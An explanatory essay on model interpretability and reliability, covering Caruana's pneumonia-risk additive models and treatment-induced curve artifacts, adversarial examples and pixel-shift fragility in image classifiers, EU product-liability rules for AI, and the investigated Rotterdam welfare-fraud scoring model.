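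Choosing logistic regression over the neural network also seems to have sacrificed less accuracy than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues report AUCs of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, where Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) studied 2,287 other patients, some of them treated at home, and predicted severe complications as well as deaths.

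In that study, the logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 cases but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how it selected features. If-then rules scored 0.851, and a simple Bayes model, which treats each finding as separate evidence, scored 0.854. Neither was significantly worse than the network, which scored 0.863. On the 14,199 patients, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02. A later dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US criminal courts, was also about how much accuracy a simple model loses.

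The 2005 study also shows how hard it is to test such a model on old records. The network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and five of them had a dire outcome. Doctors sent 280 home, also with five dire outcomes. These figures do not establish that the network chose better, because hospitals had treated 132 of its 394 patients, and nobody knows how those people would have fared at home.

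### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a method that promised to be both accurate and readable. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. If p is the predicted chance of death and x₁ to xₙ are the features, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a baseline that all patients share, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The model is ordinary logistic regression if every curve is a straight line, and it works like a credit scorecard if every curve is a set of flat steps. The 1990s experts had cut age and the other continuous features into bands. When Caruana and colleagues trained their own model on those bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

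The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and all other curves are at zero, a patient with both has a total of −0.85, so p = 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30 per cent. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, whose age contributes −0.27, the risk is 19 per cent.

The training program builds the curves from boosted trees, each limited to one feature. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the spread between the results to draw error bars around each curve.

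A sum of single curves has no room for interactions. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The program first fits a curve for each feature, then ranks all pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining errors and keeps the best few. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs, and the pneumonia model kept ten. Each pair can be viewed as a heat map. The map for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients, while among patients without cancer the risk rises with age.

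They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting from 3,956 features which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
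| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs came first on one problem and practically tied for first on the other. This comparison included no neural network, but *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) found that additive models predicted about as well as neural networks on the pneumonia data.

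### Asthma, chest pain and lung disease

The asthma pattern now appeared as a graph that dropped below zero for patients with asthma. Using the same records, Lengerich and colleagues estimated that these patients had 20 per cent lower odds of death. The odds were 18 per cent lower for patients with chronic lung disease and more than 30 per cent lower for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients' odds are also lower because they get care earlier and get more of it.

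Nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s. Caruana explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a talk, that the rule-based system had no rule about chest pain, though the neural network had probably learned the pattern. Evidently, reading one model doesn't reliably show what another has learned, even if both trained on the same patients. The missed pattern also makes the decision to reject the network look better, since fixing only the asthma error would probably have left a larger one.

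An expert can easily edit an additive model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it above zero. Deciding how far above zero to draw it is harder, because the records don't show how many asthma patients would have died at home.

Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model differs from deleting asthma's graph. Other features that often occur with asthma, such as wheezing, could take over some of its effect, which would change their graphs. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests instead adding a missing feature that is closely correlated with asthma. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk. If the missing feature is the intensity of treatment, it could help researchers understand the data, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient would not yet know its value.

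### Curves that jump where treatment starts

Asthma has a simple effect in the model, but in the wrong direction, lowering the predicted risk when it should raise it. Many of the curves for laboratory values have a different fault and jump or change direction partway along. Lengerich and colleagues traced these jumps and turns to the round numbers at which doctors begin or step up treatment.

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the pneumonia data, the risk of death rises with creatinine to a peak near 3.5 mg/dL and then falls. Above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney trouble, higher creatinine is associated with better survival. For urea nitrogen, another waste product, risk climbs steeply between 30 and 40 mg/dL and then stays level up to 80. Risk also jumps when systolic blood pressure drops below 80.

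A small calculation shows how treatment can produce such shapes. Let u(x) be the risk for untreated patients at level x of some blood test, t(x) the risk for treated patients, and q(x) the share whom doctors treat. The records then show

r(x) = (1 − q(x)) · u(x) + q(x) · t(x)

In the invented figures below, risk rises steadily without treatment and stays at 12 per cent with it. In the third row, doctors treat everyone from level 4 upwards and nobody below it. In the fourth row, the share they treat rises gradually from none at level 2 to all at level 6.

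| Level of the blood test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk with treatment | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Recorded risk, strict threshold at 4 | 10% | 15% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Recorded risk, gradual threshold | 10% | 14.3% | 16% | 15.3% | 12% |

A strict threshold produces a jump and a gradual one produces a hump, although the illness gets steadily worse. A model that fits either row well will rate a patient at level 6 as safer than one at level 3. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat could withhold treatment from the people who need it most.

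The same curve can help identify patients who should get more treatment. In the example, treatment is better than no treatment from level 2.4 upwards, so the strict threshold puts patients between 2.4 and 4 at needless risk. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that creatinine may show a similar pattern. In recent intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, the risk peaks between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and the use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6. They add that only prospective studies could establish the cause, and that some apparent jumps may be due to small numbers of patients at certain values.

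The curves change as medical practice changes. Across three sets of records from that hospital, spanning about three decades, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, the jump at 80 remained, and the reversal for creatinine grew stronger. A hospital that checked its model's curves only once could therefore miss faults that appeared later.

### Forcing a curve to go one way

One remedy is to forbid such reversals during training. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, define the constraint for a model f with one feature of interest, z, and all other features, x:

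f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0

The training program then searches only among models that satisfy this condition. In an additive model with one curve per variable, the curve for z can only rise or stay flat.

Their main example predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam from their college grades and their score on the law school admission test. An unconstrained neural network, trained on 19,064 students, sometimes predicted a lower chance of passing for students with better grades. At a test score of 15, it rated a student with a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than one with 3.5. Preventing such dips did not reduce accuracy. An additive model constrained so that a higher grade average or test score could never lower the prediction was right 94.97 per cent of the time on new cases, against 94.89 per cent for both the same model without constraints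 and the neural network.

Dips like this often come from a shortage of data. The pneumonia model also had one, an apparent fall in risk above the age of 100, where there were very few patients. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) removed the dip by enforcing monotonicity.

The constraint helps much less when treatment has caused the reversal. Suppose there are equally many patients at each level in the table above. The never-falling curve that best fits the strict-threshold row by squared error is 10 per cent at level 2 and 12.75 per cent at levels 3 to 6. Level 6 no longer looks safer than level 3, but the model still predicts 12.75 per cent for patients whose risk without treatment is 30 per cent. The curve now looks reasonable because the constraint has removed the fall in predicted risk, which was the only visible sign that something was wrong.

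Likewise, if the training program isn't allowed to give asthma a negative effect, it will normally set the effect to zero, the closest allowed value. The model would then treat asthma patients like anyone else, which still makes sending them home look safer than it is. Wang and Gupta's condition also holds only when all other features stay fixed, so a feature that often accompanies asthma could still lower these patients' scores.

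A constraint would be a mistake for some features. Low body temperature and high fever are both dangerous, so an accurate curve has to fall and then rise. Lengerich and colleagues' automatic search for suspicious curves therefore ignores valleys, which usually mark a healthy range, and reports only peaks. The creatinine curve has a valley at 1 mg/dL and a peak at 3.5 mg/dL.

Testing on held-out patients won't expose errors caused by treatment's effect on outcomes, because those patients received the same kind of care as the ones in the training data. Correcting the asthma effect could even lower the model's measured accuracy. Wang and Gupta warn more generally that a constraint may have this effect when the training and test data share a bias.

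### What a reader needs besides the curves

Doctors see at once that the asthma graph is odd because they know that asthma is a lung disease, but someone with no medical knowledge wouldn't notice. Even specialists are unsure how to interpret some of the model's other curves. For example, predicted risk jumps slightly at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, through changes in activity or health insurance. They consider two explanations for the jump at 86, that doctors may treat very old patients differently or that the jump may be an accident of training, and the graph would look the same in either case.

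Some oddities come from record-keeping. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the database had no values in that range. It recorded every normal or missing heart rate as zero, so the flat section doesn't show that heart rate makes no difference there. Caruana and colleagues discovered this only because they saw the strange curve and checked the data.

Readable curves expose treatment effects mainly when the effects are strong enough to produce a surprising shape. If good treatment halves the danger of an illness, the curve still rises, but less steeply than it should. No doctor would object to its direction, and few would know from memory how steep it ought to be.

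Whether a curve is wrong also depends on what it is used for. Caruana points out in the 2022 slides that the original pneumonia model works well for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. For that purpose, the asthma effect is correct, and changing it would make the predictions worse.

Reading every curve also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs, which an expert could go through in an afternoon. The readmission model had more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues presented only the six terms that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients.

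### The right to review a recommendation in US law

In the US, whether software that advises clinicians is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether they can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes such software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces the fourth, which requires that the software be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations for an individual patient. Software that fails this test is not banned, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate it as a device.

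The FDA's current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version published on 6 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers provide the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. According to the National Law Review, the agency now also considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor deciding on admission in a busy emergency department may have little time for that review.

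Suppose a hospital used the unrepaired pneumonia model and showed doctors how much each feature contributed to a patient's score. "Asthma: −0.22" would probably make a doctor question the score. A small contribution from a very high creatinine level probably would not, because the doctor would see only one point on the risk curve, not the peak at lower levels. In that case, a description of the patient population might be more useful than the score's breakdown, because a doctor who read that every patient in the training data had been in hospital would have a reason to doubt the model's advice about whom to send home.

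## Image classifiers that change their answer after tiny changes

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "panda". Its features are the brightness values of the pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so the model uses 150,528 features. Nobody can check an image classifier by looking at one graph at a time, as a doctor could to find the jumps in the pneumonia model's curves. In 2013, researchers reported that image classifiers can switch labels after changes to the picture that are too small for people to see.

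### A continuous score and a sudden label

Most image classifiers are neural networks that compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. If the only labels are "panda" and "gibbon", let g(x) be the panda score minus the gibbon score for picture x. The network returns "panda" when g(x) is above zero and "gibbon" when it is below. Networks usually consist of continuous functions, which makes g continuous, but the label still jumps where g crosses zero, as a loan decision does at the cut-off. The jump causes no trouble if this boundary runs between pictures that people would also tell apart.

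How close a picture is to the boundary depends on how steep g is. Suppose g changes by at most K for each unit of distance between two pictures:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K · distance(x, x′)

A picture with g(x) = 2 then keeps its label under any change smaller than 2/K. That safe distance is 0.5 for a continuous model with K = 4, but only 0.005 for a continuous model with K = 400.

With decision trees, even the score jumps at a split, because the tree gives one fixed number to every case on one side and another to every case on the other.

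### Ostriches and a panda

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would give a picture x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here f gives the label and ‖r‖ is the size of the change. The researchers could only approximate the answer, but they found a barely visible change for every picture they tried on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a series of different pictures "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in which computers normally store brightness.

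Random noise did far less damage. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with noise about sixteen times as large as the changes that always fooled a small network. People could hardly read the digits, but the network still got 51 per cent of them right. The harmful changes also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures, so they were not just accidents of one training run.

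The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. The researchers then changed each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, although people see the same panda in both.

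### Why a linear model can be unstable too

Szegedy and colleagues had described networks as "fairly discontinuous", and some researchers blamed extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the main cause was the opposite, that networks behave too much like linear models. Take a linear model with n features and change every feature by a small amount e, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. Feature i, with weight wᵢ, then adds e·|wᵢ| to the score, so the total shift is

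e·|w₁| + e·|w₂| + … + e·|wₙ| = e · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. The change to each feature stays at e however many features there are, but the shift in the score grows with n. If the directions are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only e · m · √n. For e = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the shifts are:

| Number of features | All changes push the score the same way | Random directions |
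|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 150,528 | 10.5 | 0.027 |

If the score is the log-odds of "gibbon", a shift of 10.5 can raise its probability from 0.7 per cent to 99.6 per cent. Each pixel value contributes only a trivial amount to that shift. The last column also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues' random noise had so little effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. When they changed each pixel by 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. Szegedy and colleagues had also found that a linear digit classifier was about as easy to fool as their small networks. Fooling it took an average change of 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two of the networks.

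So a model can be linear, monotonic and continuous and still surprise people. Someone with all 150,528 weights and a computer could predict the change in output exactly, but a person comparing the two pictures looks at the pandas rather than the pixel values. High dimensionality is enough to cause surprise here, even without the irregular rules in Lazar's account.

The calculation assumes that the average weight stays at 0.01 as the number of features grows. If weights shrank in proportion to 1/√n instead, the shift for 150,528 features would be about 0.27, still much larger than for 100 features but often too small to change a label. The account is also less convincing for deep networks, many of which consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, because the account assumes that a picture and its altered copy lie on roughly the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural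 Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that many pieces lay between them, and that the harmful directions crossed more pieces than random ones did.

### Patterns that predict well but that nobody can see

The same change can fool networks trained on different pictures, and neither steepness nor the number of features explains why. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the pictures contain faint patterns that do predict the label. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that lowers its errors, whether or not people can see it. A tiny change to the picture can then reverse such a pattern while leaving an animal's ears and tail unchanged.

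Their main experiment had four steps.

1. They took an ordinary training picture, say of a dog, and chose a new label for it, say "cat".
2. They changed the picture very slightly, so that an ordinary network labelled it "cat". People still saw a dog.
3. They stored the picture under the label "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

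To a person, the training set looked like a collection of mistakes. In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, such as giving every dog the label "cat". The new networks got the following shares of normal pictures right, on a small-picture dataset called CIFAR-10 and on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
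|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The last row is more impressive, although its numbers are lower, because a network that had learned from visible shapes under the fixed rule would call a normal dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. With random labels, a little visible information could have leaked into the training set, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind.

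They also did the reverse, building a training set that mostly lacked the faint patterns. Networks trained on that set in the ordinary way were much less affected by small changes. This result supports their explanation, but they do not claim the explanation covers every case. Another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed harmful changes that do not use these patterns and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

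These patterns are an extreme form of nonintuitiveness. A manager can read the rule about web browsers, even if it's unclear why it works, but nobody can see the patterns these networks respond to. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models depend on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That seems right for explanations that point to visible parts of a picture. An explanation could truthfully state that the model used a pattern people cannot see, but few people would find it useful.

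Researchers do not yet know whether the patterns belong to the objects or are by-products of how people make and store pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises this question and describes an experiment in which people guessed how a computer would label such images. The guesses were well above chance for most of the images. People may therefore be able to simulate these models in part, at least when they are given the possible labels.

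### Moving the picture by one pixel

All of these changes were found by deliberate search, so a model's maker might reply that they would hardly ever occur by accident. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six networks on changes that do occur by accident. They moved or resized each of 1,000 photographs by a single pixel, without searching for the most harmful change.

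The label changed in up to about 30 per cent of cases. The highest rates came from a rather artificial set-up, in which the photograph was shrunk and placed in a black frame. Moving the edges of an ordinary crop by one pixel changed the label in 5 to 14 per cent of cases for the five networks whose figures are listed.

The answers change mainly because networks skip positions to reduce computation. Suppose one part of a network responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its patch, and the next layer keeps every second position. The response survives only if the eye falls on an even-numbered pixel. In one of the six networks, the combined skips keep only one position in 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the result unchanged. Training on shifted copies helps, but mainly for pictures that resemble the training photographs.

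A one-pixel shift looks small to a person, but it is not small by Szegedy and colleagues' measure, because it can greatly change the pixel values along every edge in the picture. A model that is stable under one kind of small change may therefore be unstable under the other.

Newer networks handle shifts better. Shifman and Weiss (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that DINOv2, a large modern network, kept its label in 97.6 per cent of random one-pixel shifts. It kept its label for 93.5 per cent of pictures under the worst one-pixel shift, and for 84.2 per cent under the worst shift of up to nine pixels. Its internal description of the picture, which other programs may use, was less stable. When Shifman and Weiss used that description to find the most similar picture in a set of 1,300, a one-pixel shift was enough to change the answer for nearly 40 per cent of images.

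Their remedy was to choose a crop of the picture by a fixed rule before the network processes it, so that the original and the shifted copy usually yield the same crop. This raised DINOv2's worst-case figure for one-pixel shifts to 98.7 per cent but lowered its accuracy from 84.1 to 82.7 per cent. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) instead redesigns the network, and reports that the new design withstands realistic shifts better than several standard ones.

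### How stable image models are in 2026

Deliberate changes are still a problem. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a program searches for a small change to each training picture that makes the model more likely to misclassify it, then trains the model on the altered version. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to reduce one network's error rate on altered images of digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

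*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models that have such defences, using results from a public leaderboard. The best one for ImageNet labels 78.8 per cent of normal pictures correctly, but only 62.1 per cent under a standard attack that can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The best ordinary model labels 91.0 per cent of normal pictures correctly. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but the defended ImageNet models still score 8.5 percentage points lower on average than ordinary models of the same design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted ones may do better.

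A model can be stable and still be hard for people to predict. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two defended networks disagreed, one preferring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks tested matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

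The first result is less bad than it sounds. The two networks gave opposite answers on each image, so exactly one of them agreed with any given person, and the average had to be about 50 per cent. The result does show that none of the four networks agreed with people clearly more often than the others. Testing 17 other defended networks on the same images is more informative, because Reznik and colleagues had not used them to generate any of the images. These networks agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The images were unusually hard, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs.

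### When the explanation is invisible

Suppose an insurer uses an image classifier to assess photographs of damaged cars, and it rejects a claim. The driver asks for a counterfactual explanation, meaning the smallest change to the photograph that would reverse the decision. To find it, the insurer would have to solve the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues, and the result could likewise be a second photograph that looks identical to the first. This would show an engineer that the decision was fragile, but it would not tell the driver why the claim failed or what to do next.

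*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions, and called these altered images "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) later identified conditions under which methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent.

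Counterfactual explanations seem to explain something, while adversarial examples do not. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), *Semantics and explanation* (2020) attributes this difference to the fact that people explain things to each other in meaningful terms. A loan applicant understands "income", but the red value of pixel 40,112 means nothing to anybody. Others attribute the difference to how distance is measured. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) therefore also penalises changes according to a measure of how different two images look.

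A better measure of distance can produce a change that the driver can see, such as a deeper dent. But the insurer chooses the measure, much as a lender chooses the benchmark for its letter, and a different measure could give a different explanation. If the model responded to one of the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, the driver would also not learn this from a picture of a deeper dent.

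### Proving that a model caused an accident

Sudden changes of label also complicate negligence claims when somebody gets hurt. Suppose a car's camera system briefly labels a cyclist as a road sign and the car brakes too late. To prove negligence, the cyclist would normally have to show that the maker could have foreseen the danger. The maker might answer that it had tested thousands of similar scenes without a failure. Those tests are good evidence about scenes in between if the model's score changes gradually, but much weaker evidence if it changes steeply. However, researchers have published examples of this kind of failure since 2013, so a maker can foresee that it will happen even if nobody can foresee when. The outcome may depend on how broadly a court describes the risk.

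Proving the cause of the error is also hard. If the car stored the exact image, an expert can reproduce the error by rerunning the model. If it stored only a compressed or resized copy, the model may label it correctly. Even an expert who reproduces the error may be unable to identify what in the image caused it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes such claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

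Under Article 9, once claimants have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, if that is proportionate. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective.

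Disclosure alone would not help the cyclist much, since one of the networks that Reznik and colleagues tested has about 197 million adjustable numbers. Article 10 therefore has a separate rule for complexity. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if, despite disclosure, two conditions hold:

- technical or scientific complexity, for example, makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant
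- the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely

The recitals in the Council of the European Union's text name machine learning as a possible source of this complexity. They also say that claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how these make causation harder to prove. In the cyclist's case, an expert might shift the stored image by a pixel or two in many directions and count how often the label changes. That could show that a defect is likely without explaining the model. Under the same recitals, courts would presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires. This matters if nobody can reproduce the error without the original image.

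The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible, whatever the maker itself knew, although member states may restrict this defence. More than a decade of published experiments should make the defence hard to use if a court regards the defect as general instability, but it looks stronger if the court sees one unpredictable error on one image. No court has yet had to decide this under the new directive. The maker's liability to the victim stays the same if a third party deliberately exploits a weakness that makes the product defective.

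The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Someone who loses only a loan or a welfare payment because of a faulty model cannot claim under it. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

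## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model with 315 features

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits, and each year the city investigates some of them for fraud or mistakes. From 2017 to 2021, it chose many of the people to investigate using a model that scored recipients on 315 features. Most of these features are easy to understand, such as age, number of children and days at the current address, but it is much harder to work out how the model used them.

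Outsiders know a lot about this model because reporters obtained it. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) published its findings jointly with the magazine WIRED. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the reporters asked governments across Europe for such systems, and only Rotterdam handed over both its code and the trained model. The city withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but the file behind the charts turned out to contain the actual records, without names.

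### From a score to a home visit

Rotterdam built the model with the consulting firm Accenture. Like many credit models, it consists of boosted trees. Each of its 500 trees contains up to nine questions, such as whether the recipient is a woman. The model adds up the trees' outputs and scales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. Somebody working out one person's score by hand would have to follow a path through all 500 trees.

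The city ranked recipients by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year, so whether someone was investigated depended partly on how everyone else scored. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others got home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and, for some people, the loss of their benefits.

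The training data came from about 12,700 past investigations, which the city had labelled as fraud or no fraud. About half were labelled fraud, although random checks found irregularities in only about 21 per cent of recipients. Many of the investigations followed anonymous tips or were themed, meaning that they targeted a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered fraud more often than themed investigations did, and more of the tips were about women, the model would learn to associate women with fraud even if men committed just as much.

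The data also included only 52 recipients under 27. This age group makes up about 7 per cent of the city's welfare population, so a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was the model's most important feature, with nearly three times the influence of the next one, and the youngest people got the highest scores.

### Changing one trait at a time

Braun and colleagues tested each trait by changing it in copies of the data and leaving the other features alone. For gender, they scored one copy with everyone listed as a woman and another with everyone listed as a man. Being a woman added almost 0.02 to the average score, while age alone could move the average by 0.109. The model still flagged women about 1.25 times as often as men, because a small shift is enough to push people near the cut-off over it.

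The reporters also split this test by parenthood. Being a woman added 0.018 for people with children and 0.022 for people without. The difference between these two effects measures the interaction:

[f(woman, children) − f(man, children)] − [f(woman, no children) − f(man, no children)] = 0.018 − 0.022 = −0.004

If the two features did not interact, the result would be zero. An interaction of 0.004 is small, but it is an average over thousands of people whose other features differ. An average effect of 0.02 could combine an effect of 0.05 for some people with none for others.

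The reporters found larger effects when they changed several traits together. They varied gender, children, financial difficulties and the length of the person's current or last relationship. Women with children, a two-year relationship and 500 days of financial difficulties scored highest. The model flagged mothers with financial difficulties almost three times as often as men with the opposite traits. The test does not show why a two-year relationship goes with a high score.

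Changing one trait can mean changing several features. A person recorded as a parent must also have at least one child, so the reporters had to change both entries together. They found more than 130 such dependencies, and some of their invented people may still have been unrealistic. They could show that the model gave young people and women higher scores, but without the outcomes of the investigations, they could not tell whether these groups had committed more fraud.

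With 315 features, the number of possible interactions is

- 315 × 314 / 2 = 49,455 pairs
- 315 × 314 × 313 / 6 = 5,159,805 triples

The model cannot have used every possible combination of features. Before the final scaling, features interact only if they appear in the same tree, and a tree with nine questions contains at most 36 pairs of features. The 500 trees therefore contain at most 18,000 pairs and 42,000 triples. A computer could list them, but a person who spent one minute on a graph of each pair would need up to 300 hours.

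This seems to be the kind of model Lazar had in mind, in which a large number of features leads to irregular rules and then to unexpected correlations. But the most troubling patterns the reporters found are fairly simple. People who had not passed the city's Dutch language requirement scored higher, as did parents and young people, and the reporters could see each of these patterns by changing a single trait. The way past cases were selected may explain some of them. Interactions between features could produce stranger patterns, but the reporters could test only a few combinations and chose them partly based on the single-trait results.

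### How many interacting facts people can follow

In a three-way interaction, the combined effect of two features depends on a third. For example, having children might reduce the gender penalty for people with money problems and increase it for everyone else. A fourth feature, such as the length of a relationship, could change that pattern again.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues asked people to interpret interactions between variables shown in bar charts. More variables usually mean more to remember, so the researchers kept the amount of material as equal as they could, for example by comparing two three-way interactions with a single four-way one. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that four interacting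 variables are about the most a person can process.

People's confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. The university warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task and so make the wrong decision.

The reporters' profile of the struggling mother already varied four traits. Halford's participants had an easier task than anyone reading the Rotterdam model, because the charts showed which variables mattered. People can avoid the limit by looking at one case at a time, as the reporters did, but they then learn about that case rather than the general rule.

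Models can be difficult to explain even without interactions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a linear model with no interactions to predict apartment prices in New York. In the first experiment, about 1,000 people recruited online used the model, and about 250 others made their estimates without one. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model got the same predictions. The researchers varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether people could see its weights.

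People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than even the people who saw no weights, even though the eight weights and the starting value were enough to calculate the prediction exactly. A linear model may be mathematically simple and still contain too much information for people to use.

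The researchers measured trust by how closely people's own price estimates followed the model's. They found no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this. The difference in reported confidence was not significant in the second experiment. For ordinary apartments, people's estimates would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the model's.

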